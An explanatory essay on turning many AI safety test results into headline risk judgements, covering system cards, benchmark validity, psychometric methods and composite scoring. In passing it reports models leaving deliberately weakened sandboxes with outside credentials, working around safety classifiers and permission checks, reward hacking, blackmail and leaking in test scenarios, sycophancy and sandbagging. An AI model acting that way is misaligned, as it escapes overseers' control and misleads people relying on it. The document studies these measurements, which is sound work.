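# Summarising many safety indicators into headline judgements about AI models

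## What a headline safety judgement says

A headline safety judgement is a short public statement about how dangerous an AI model is. It may be a score, a letter grade, a level such as "High", or a phrase such as "very low risk". It is based on the results of many separate tests that the developer, a government institute or an outside firm has run on the model. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from a lot of text to answer questions and write code, and that can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most people who have to make decisions about a model read only the statement, not the test results.

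Developers usually publish both the indicators and the headline judgement in a system card, which reports a model's evaluations and the developer's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. The company puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) at "low rather than very low" in one sentence of the summary. The chapter most relevant to that judgement takes up nearly fifty pages and has 24 subsections after its introduction. They cover monitoring of the model's use inside the company, an automated audit of its behaviour, tests of honesty, analyses of its internal workings, and trials of whether it can complete a hidden side task without detection.

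The results were mixed. On the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, but better than Mythos 5. It accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5, but ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and it was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at covert side tasks. Monitoring detected it working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

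Readers can't recover any of this from the word "low". Anthropic attributes its move from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a score in that chapter. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the full reasoning and bases the verdict on eight numbered claims. Test scores can support the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but they help very little in showing that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient, which is another of the eight.

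### From indicators to risk

An *indicator* is one measured result about a model, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. A *headline judgement* is a short statement that summarises many indicators. Much confusion about headlines arises because readers mistake different kinds of indicators for the same thing.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone uses or prompts it well. In November Anthropic had Mythos 5.2 look for 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, and it found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Propensity* is how often a model behaves in a given way in given circumstances. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that Anthropic staff had deliberately weakened. Most of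 the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox, and in 3.1% of scenarios the model used credentials or files from outside it. That figure applies only to those circumstances. The rate could be far lower in routine office work, or higher where there is an incentive to misbehave that no tester thought to include.

A *safeguard* is a measure around or inside a model that prevents or limits harmful use or behaviour. A common example is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and blocks the dangerous ones. *Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its severity, in a stated deployment.

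In an invented example, one firm's staff use a modest model called Alder at work, while a powerful model called Birch is on sale to the public. Each refuses 98% of the harmful requests it receives.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests per year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share refused | 98% | 98% |
| Requests answered | 20 | 20,000 |
| Share of answers good enough to help an attacker | 1% | 50% |
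| Share of those that an outside filter stops | 0% | 95% |
| Useful answers that reach an attacker per year | 0.2 | 500 |

Birch gives attackers 2,500 times as many useful answers as Alder, although the two models have the same refusal rate and only Birch has a filter. Without the filter, Birch's 500 useful answers a year would rise to 10,000. If Birch kept the filter and admitted only vetted customers, who together send 1,000 harmful requests a year, the number would fall to 0.5, close to Alder's. Severity matters as well as the count, because each useful answer can do more damage if Birch can also run code on outside networks.

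The calculation is crude. It treats refusal and filtering as independent, but someone skilled enough to talk a model out of refusing may well also know how to get past a filter, so 500 is probably too low. It also leaves out anything the models might do wrong on their own initiative, which a refusal rate does not help predict.

### Scores, levels and verdicts

Evaluators get from indicators to a headline by a formula, by a threshold or by judgement.

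A *computed score* comes from a formula. For example, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, according to *Claude Opus 5*, a system card commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. An *assigned level* comes from a threshold, a stated point at which a model enters a higher risk level or stronger safeguards are required. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's determination that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. A *verdict* comes from judgement. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low".

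Readers can check a score, a level and a verdict in different ways. Anyone who has the inputs and the formula can recompute a score. A reader who doubts a level can look up its threshold and judge whether the tests show that the model has crossed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) makes this easier by listing many of its evaluations under the level they inform. A reader who doubts a verdict can only examine the argument for it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. No measurement changed, and a reader with only the measurements could not have told which word was right.

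In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's risk assessments as "a function of vibes". By his account, the staff gather a lot of data and then decide, without saying what higher number would have changed the decision. He adds that most of the resulting decisions are good, and he tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2. Using judgement lets Anthropic consider evidence that a formula fixed in advance might have left out, such as the incidents that led it to raise its estimate in August. But outsiders cannot tell beforehand what evidence would change the verdict, so they cannot easily hold the company to it.

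The three methods also overlap in practice. A computed score can be one input to a level, and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold often takes judgement.

### What is under judgement

Headlines about "a model" can refer to its *weights* or to a *product* built on them. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds. The product is the weights plus what the developer adds, such as filters, standing instructions and rules about who may have access.

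Testing a model's weights can give different results from testing a product built on them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and that Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Fable users therefore sometimes get answers from a different model. A test of the Mythos weights alone would miss this, and testing the Fable product would not show what an approved Mythos customer, or someone who stole the weights, could do.

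Test results often come without this information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network named Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds, well down the article, that the models AISI tested lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks found in the public versions. The result shows what the model can do without those guardrails, which matters to anyone worried about jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). It does not establish what an ordinary subscriber can get the product to do. The same caution applies to Opus 5.5, which refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared when working as an agent (carrying out tasks on a computer by itself),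 because Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production.

Even a plain word such as "low" may cover less than it seems to. The misalignment verdict in Anthropic's August report concerns catastrophic harm, which the company argues is less likely to come from outside customers' use of its models than from its own internal use. A hospital that reads "low" as an assurance about its patient chatbot is therefore misreading the verdict.

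Other headlines grade a whole company on matters such as its policies and openness. A company can get a good grade even if its model is dangerous, or a bad grade even if its model is harmless.

### "Safer than" and "safe enough"

A comparative claim ranks models, while an absolute claim classifies a single model as acceptable or unacceptable. To make an absolute claim, an evaluator needs a statement of how much harm is tolerable and in which deployment.

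Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a Frontier Hazard Tracker that compares leading models on 17 criteria. One of them is reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 test scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For these scenarios, there is little doubt about the order of the models at the extremes. Whether 0.8% is acceptable is a separate question, and the answer may depend on whether the model is drafting emails or changing a bank's payment software overnight.

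How much safer a model looks also depends on which model it is compared with. Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, and Help Net Security put "less sandbox-breaking behavior" in the title of its article. But Mythos 5.2 shows almost no improvement over Opus 5.5, which left its sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios.

Developers sometimes report both how risky a model is and how that risk compares with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 finds "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Both claims can be true, but a reader who remembers only one will be either too calm or too worried.

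An absolute claim that rests on a comparison is more awkward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, argues that Opus 5 poses very low alignment risk because Fable 5 does, and Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying traits. This is a sensible way to save work when a company releases a new model every few weeks. But any error in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5, however careful the comparison. By 1 September, Anthropic's own estimate of alignment risk was "low" rather than "very low", because of evidence unrelated to how Opus 5 compares with Fable 5.

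### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property that people take it to measure. It is a problem in safety testing because testers can almost never measure the harm itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of biological weapons. Testers do not carry out an attack to see whether a model would help, so they use proxies, such as accuracy on biology questions or the time a model saves in planning. CSET separates tests of a model's outputs, which assess whether it is capable, from tests of its effect on people and their surroundings, which assess whether it is useful to someone with bad intentions. For example, a model can reproduce a laboratory protocol perfectly and still add nothing to what an attacker could find online.

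A score can be valid for one use and invalid for another, so it makes little sense to call a test "valid" without naming the use. Engadget reported that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in the Zero Energy simulation on its first try. But Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login credentials. Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of what the model can do once an attacker has a foothold in a small, weakly defended network, but the score has poor validity as a measure of its ability to get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. It also names barriers between the simulation and real harm, including the defenders who would be watching a live network.

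One exercise can yield several scores that measure different things. Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 to work on demanding scientific problems. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 told the company that they could not have finished without the model, according to thezvi. Yet no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants were describing how much they felt the model had helped them, while the graders were assessing whether the plan might work. The graders' scores matter more for a judgement about weapons, and quoting only the 13 out of 16 would give a much more alarming impression.

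Refusal rates have a similar weakness. Single-prompt tests measure fairly well whether a chatbot refuses an openly harmful request made once. But a user can also start with something innocent and shift the context gradually. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, in a paper of 13 November, argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

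### Who relies on headlines

A release committee at the developer decides whether to launch a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Its members can read all the evidence, so for them the headline judgement mostly records a conclusion. Outside evaluators also have some influence at this stage. Anthropic states that their findings contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions.

Buyers decide whether to adopt a product and what to give it access to, usually with much less information. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* warned banks that GPT-6.2 was on sale to the public with cyber capabilities comparable to those OpenAI had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. It said banks must now assume that attackers have the same tools as defenders. That is a prudent planning assumption, but how true it is depends on how well the public version's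 guardrails hold, which a capability level doesn't measure.

Regulators decide whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether to step in. Anthropic's compliance framework, for example, covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Other public bodies use test results to advise others. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

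Journalists decide which few facts reach people who will never see a system card. Help Net Security gave one sentence to Anthropic's "low" judgement for Mythos 5.2. The same article reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, which affects how much readers can rely on the "low" judgement.

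## Checking what the indicators measure before combining them

Putting results from eight benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks, each with a scoring rule) on a common scale and taking the mean makes sense only if the benchmarks have something in common, run in the same direction, and each measure roughly what their names suggest. Often at least one of these conditions fails. Two benchmarks may test the same behaviour, which then counts twice. A model may gain on one benchmark by getting worse on another. A score may mostly reflect how capable the model is, or a quirk of the formula behind it.

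Evaluators can look for all of these problems in results they already have. Most of the methods come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities and traits with tests.

### Comparing two rankings

The simplest check is whether two benchmarks put the same models in the same order. *Rank correlation* measures this on a scale from −1 to +1. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each score with the model's position in the ranking. If there are no ties, the formula is

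ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. If two rankings of five models differ only in that one pair of neighbours has swapped places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, ρ is −1. A value near zero means that a model's place in one ranking gives little clue to its place in the other.

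Two benchmarks may have a high rank correlation because they test the same behaviour, or because they test different behaviours that both improve as models become more capable. The correlation also depends on which models are included, and an estimate from a small set can be badly wrong.

### Item response theory

A plain pass rate treats every question alike, although nearly every model passes some questions and nearly every model fails others. *Item response theory* is a statistical model that infers a hidden trait from answers to test items of differing difficulty. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

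P = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's level on the hidden trait.
- b is the item's difficulty. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of passing.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ moves past b.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If two models, one at θ = 1 and the other at θ = −1, answer an item with difficulty 0 and a = 1, they pass with probabilities of 73% and 27% respectively. If a is 3, the probabilities are 95% and 5%, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of which model gave it.

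A fitting procedure estimates θ, a and b by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Psychometricians call θ "ability", a term from exams that can mislead here. On a benchmark of harmful requests, where refusing counts as passing, θ is a propensity to refuse.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied this model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, in what they describe as the largest psychometric analysis of such benchmarks so far. They kept 5,067 of the 5,255 items after removing unanswered items and items on which all models did the same. Within every benchmark, discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items, but a pass rate gives every item equal weight.

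Short tests can replace long ones, though they keep all the long tests' weaknesses. When a program chose about ten items one at a time to suit the model being tested, the resulting rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings, at 1–3% of the usual cost. Unusual patterns of answers can also help reveal deliberate underperformance.

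The method needs care here because the study had fewer than 200 models for thousands of items, whereas a human exam may have thousands of test-takers. To test the estimates' reliability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised that to 68%.

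### How many traits the benchmarks share

*Factor analysis* uses the correlations among many measures to identify a smaller number of hidden traits, or factors, that could produce those correlations. It treats each measure as a weighted sum of the factors, with weights called loadings, plus a part unique to that measure. If a single trait called "safety" influenced scores on all eight benchmarks, one factor would reproduce the correlations fairly well.

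Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score on every item, using each model's estimated θ on each benchmark. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an error of 0.32 on a standard measure where values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Three was also the smallest number of factors to meet the usual threshold on another standard measure of fit.

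| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness |
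| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.89 between models' estimated levels on the two. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.77 and −0.67), meaning that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm was moderately related to it (0.65).

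The exact number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. One variant of the analysis keeps two, and so does one criterion in a separate analysis of the individual items. The paper treats the existence of at least two factors as the robust finding.

The factor names may also be misleading. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusals, but it groups with TruthfulQA. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks whose scoring relies on string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise patterns in the data and are not necessarily validated constructs. The pattern could also differ in other models, since the 192 in the study are mostly open-weight models and smaller commercial ones, and do not include models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6.2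 Astra.

### Averaging scores that pull in opposite directions

Suppose a hypothetical model, Cedar, scores 95 on HarmBench, 93 on SORRY-Bench and 40 on OR-Bench-Hard. It refuses almost everything, including many harmless requests. Another hypothetical model, Elm, scores 70, 66 and 92 on the same benchmarks. It is much more helpful than Cedar but also much easier to misuse. Both models average 76, so the average hides the largest difference between them.

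The same cancellation occurs in the real data. The mean pairwise correlation among the three benchmarks is −0.18. Reversing only OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means refusing harmless requests, changes the mean to +0.78.

If k measures each have a variance of 1 and their mean pairwise correlation is r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With three measures, reversing one benchmark raises r from −0.18 to 0.78, which quadruples the variance between the models' averages from 0.21 to 0.85. When those averages lie close together, a little noise is enough to reorder the models.

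Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by trying to recover the ranking on the full average from 25 well-chosen items. The rank correlation with the true order rose from 0.79 before the reversal to 0.96 after it. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with 25 items drawn at random, the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their more sophisticated ways of choosing items produced.

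The reversed average is a consistent measure of strictness, but not a better safety score. After the reversal, Cedar scores 83 and Elm 48, and a model that refused every request would score 100. Someone who wants a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones wants both original scores to be high, so reversing one doesn't help, and it is better to report the two separately. An evaluator who still wants a single number has to decide how many wrongly refused requests are as bad as one harmful answer, which can't be worked out from the correlation between the scores.

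### The same models in different orders

The eight benchmarks above mostly test a chatbot's answers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for agents, running them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, an attack called prompt injection. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks.

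Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them very differently. Four of the 18 show how large the differences can be. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labelled harmless.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
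| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge specificity. A developer choosing a model by one of these scores could easily pick one they would reject based on another.

AgentHarm scores an agent on how much of a harmful task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, so it may rank first partly because it fails at tasks it attempts. Its InjecAgent score of 0.32 is based only on the 116 of 300 items where it gave valid output. Counting every invalid output as a successful attack would lower the score to 0.12, and counting every one as safe would raise it to 0.74.

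Chance in the choice of test items probably doesn't explain the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half and scored the halves separately, the two sets of scores agreed closely. But each model ran only once on each benchmark, so it is unknown how much scores vary between runs.

The study also shows how small samples can mislead. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a rank correlation of −0.64. That looked like a trade-off, in which models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour were also more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The figure for 18 models is also unstable, because leaving out a single developer's models can move it as low as −0.22 or as high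 as +0.39. The larger sample therefore gives no evidence of a trade-off, but it doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated either.

### When benchmarks ought to disagree

These benchmarks may disagree because they measure different things. Spotting danger in someone else's actions, resisting a planted instruction and turning down a harmful job are different tasks. The benchmarks could therefore rank models differently without any of them being wrong, just as a driving test and an eye test may rank people differently.

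Wang and colleagues accept this, and say that disagreement between the benchmarks does not make any of them invalid. I think it is often a reason to keep them all. But the reply does not justify using one score as a stand-in for the others, or calling any one of them the agent's "safety".

HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer all test refusals of harmful requests, yet a factor analysis put them on three different factors. Either "refusing harmful requests" covers several distinct behaviours, or at least one of the benchmarks partly measures something else. Factor analysis alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the test items and check the scorer.

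Psychometricians look for *convergent validity*, meaning that tests of the same property should agree. Wang and colleagues found one encouraging case when they compared AgentHarm with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they put to the models inside three published jailbreak prompts. Both benchmarks score compliance with harmful requests, and their rank correlation across 19 models was +0.72 after an adjustment for the models' general knowledge. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from +0.17 to +0.97 when they resampled the developers. A similar check between the two prompt-injection benchmarks was inconclusive because AgentDojo had results for only five models.

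### A formula that rewards a constant answer

Sometimes the test items are reasonable and the trouble is in the arithmetic. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe. *Recall* is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

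Now take a program that labels every record unsafe without reading it. Let π be the share of records that really are unsafe. The program catches all of them, so its recall is 1. A share π of its labels are correct, so its precision is π. Substituting gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records were unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model best at recognising harmless records, o3-mini, got 97% of them right but scored only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones.

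This happens because F1 gives no direct credit for correctly leaving a harmless record alone, which computer scientists had known for years. The score also depends on the mix of records. If 90% of them were unsafe, the same program would score 0.947.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives a program that labels every record unsafe 0.5, the same as random guessing. Specificity alone has the opposite flaw to F1, since a program that labels everything safe scores a perfect 1. A simple precaution for any benchmark is to work out the score of a model that responds the same way to every input. For example, a model that refuses everything gets the top score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests.

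### How much of a safety score is capability

A safety score may rise simply because models become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known treatment of this problem. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models, to give each model a single capability score. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the test results. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.

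Correlations with general capability varied widely between benchmarks. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Resistance to jailbreaks had weak to moderate negative correlations, from −0.28 to −0.43. Sycophancy, the habit of giving the answer a user prefers, got worse with capability (−0.67). So did scores on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.88. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and to the computing power used in training.

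A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores rise with capability. If a more capable model makes fewer false statements, its users benefit whatever the cause. But when someone adds such scores into a safety index, the index goes up with each more capable model, even though the model may also know more about weapons. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee quality either, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would have one.

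The 2026 studies support one part of this work particularly well, the claim that the choice of metric matters. In 2024, Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same language test, one correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and the other at 0.20. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in R-Judge. For the same answers from the same 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while specificity had one of 0.16. Saying that a benchmark "tracks capability" therefore means little without naming the metric.

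Any correlation between a safety indicator and capability is provisional, because it can change as more models are tested. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between R-Judge specificity and MMLU across their first nine models, but it fell to 0.16 as they added more. They also scored how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but it shrank to −0.16 across 40. The uncertainty is large enough that this change could be due to chance.

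Capability also does not determine how a model will behave. o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 have similar scores on knowledge tests, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in only 19%. Knowledge tests are a narrow measure of capability, especially for agents, so some of the gap might reflect skills they do not measure, but it is still too large for a safety evaluator to ignore.

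Incoherent answers from weak models can also distort safety scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small open models on five benchmark suites. In most of the suites, an automated judge scored each answer 1 if safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if ambiguous, which included gibberish and irrelevant replies. A model that produced only gibberish would therefore average 0.5, the same as one that refused half of the harmful requests and fully complied with the rest.

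This mattered because ambiguous verdicts dominated the results. They were more common when the model's output was less fluent, and counting them in other reasonable ways changed the rankings substantially, even though the answers stayed the same. On a multiple-choice test of social bias, one small DeepSeek model scored near zero largely because it kept replying with words such as "Okay" instead of the letter needed for scoring. A reader could easily have taken that score to mean that the model was extremely biased.

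### From test behaviour to risk

Benchmarks that pass all these checks still only describe behaviour on a test. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to see how well they support claims about harm outside the test. They checked the benchmarks for both parts of risk that safety engineers consider, likelihood and severity.

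In 79% of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass/fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. A plain failure rate can count help with an insult and help with a nerve agent as one failure each. The rate also doesn't measure the probability of harm in use, though people often read it that way.

Yu and colleagues describe the link between a benchmark and real harm as a chain of proxies. Designers begin with a broad worry, such as toxic speech, turn it into a set of prompts, and then score the model's replies. Each step can lose part of the original worry. For example, if a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily encounter half as much harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to the harm they experience. The link is even weaker for the 68% of benchmarks that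 rely on single exchanges.

One remedy is to combine a failure rate with an estimate of how often people make that kind of request in real use. Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar benchmark scores could then differ tenfold in implied risk, much as Alder and Birch did with identical refusal rates. The estimate will be rough, and good data on real use are hard to get outside the companies that run the models. But the evaluator at least has to state an assumption about exposure, which a bare score leaves out.

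Coverage is harder to fix, because a benchmark can't contain a question about a danger that nobody has thought of. By the review's count, 81% of the benchmarks test only predefined, known risks. Yu and colleagues accept that no list of risks will ever be complete, but they want more open-ended searching for new failures. Stating which known risks a benchmark leaves out is much easier, yet only 72 of the 210 do. Anyone combining the other 138 has to work out the gaps from the test items.

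## Combining scores with weights, averages and minimums

Once evaluators have checked their indicators, they can use a stated formula to combine them into a single number, called a *composite score*. They have to choose a common scale, a weight for each indicator and a rule for merging them, and different defensible choices can put different models first. The score therefore depends on judgement, even though it looks more objective than a verdict.

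International bodies faced this problem earlier, when they began to rank countries on matters such as competitiveness and innovation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) give detailed advice in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The first of its ten steps is to define what the composite should measure. Scaling is the fifth step, and weighting and aggregation are the sixth. The handbook describes building a composite as more a craft than an application of accepted scientific rules.

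An invented example with three models shows how much these steps affect the result. Higher scores are better on all four indicators. Safeguard strength is the share of a model's harmful answers that an outside filter stops.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Resists prompt injection | Safeguard strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
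| C | 98 | 55 | 80 | 70 |

The plain averages are 76.25 for A, 75.75 for C and 75 for B. A comes first even though its filter lets through 70% of the model's harmful answers.

### Putting indicators on a common scale

Indicators often come in different units, such as percentages, minutes and marks out of ten. Even two percentages may not be comparable, because 75% on an easy test and 75% on a hard one are different achievements. The OECD manual lists nine ways to bring indicators onto a common scale. One of them, *min-max scaling*, sets the lowest value in the group to 0 and the highest to 1:

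I = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is a model's score on an indicator, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores in the group on that indicator. For refusing harmful requests, B's scaled score is 0 because its score of 75 is the lowest of the three, and C's is 1 because its score is the highest. Averaging the scaled scores leaves the models in the same order as before.

Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth model, D, which scores 20, 95, 20 and 20. It answers almost anything and has hardly any protection.

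| Average of scaled scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 0.717 | 0.393 | 0.556 | – |
| With D | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.692 | 0.250 |

B now ranks above C, although neither model changed. A buyer choosing between them would get opposite advice depending on whether the table included a model that nobody would buy.

This happened because D stretched some ranges much more than others. Without D, refusal scores ran from 75 to 98, so B's 23-point shortfall spanned the whole scale. With D, they ran from 20 to 98, and the same shortfall spanned less than a third of it. The range for answering harmless requests, where C is weakest, barely changed. The scaling in effect changed the weights, although the evaluator had called them equal throughout. One point of refusal moved the composite about twice as much as one point of safeguard strength without D, but only about 0.7 times as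 much with D.

The OECD warns that extreme values can distort min-max scores and become unintended benchmarks. Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a model is from the group's average, share this weakness to some degree, and they also change when the group changes. Ranks are less sensitive to extremes, but they discard the size of every gap, so a model that trails by one point looks the same as one that trails by fifty.

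Fixed endpoints solve this problem. If the evaluator sets the ends of every scale at 0 and 100 in advance, adding D does not affect the other models. The evaluator then has to defend the endpoints, especially the assumption that going from 30 to 40 means about as much on one indicator as on another.

A composite score also depends on how the evaluator treats missing results. If A's developer never publishes the safeguard result, averaging A's other three scores gives 91.7, and A wins easily. Filling the gap with an estimate is reasonable when results are missing by accident, but a developer may leave out a result because it is bad. According to the OECD, no statistical test can detect whether values are missing because of what they are. An evaluator who can't get the result should therefore leave A's composite blank, or at least show what it would be with a pessimistic guess for the missing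 result.

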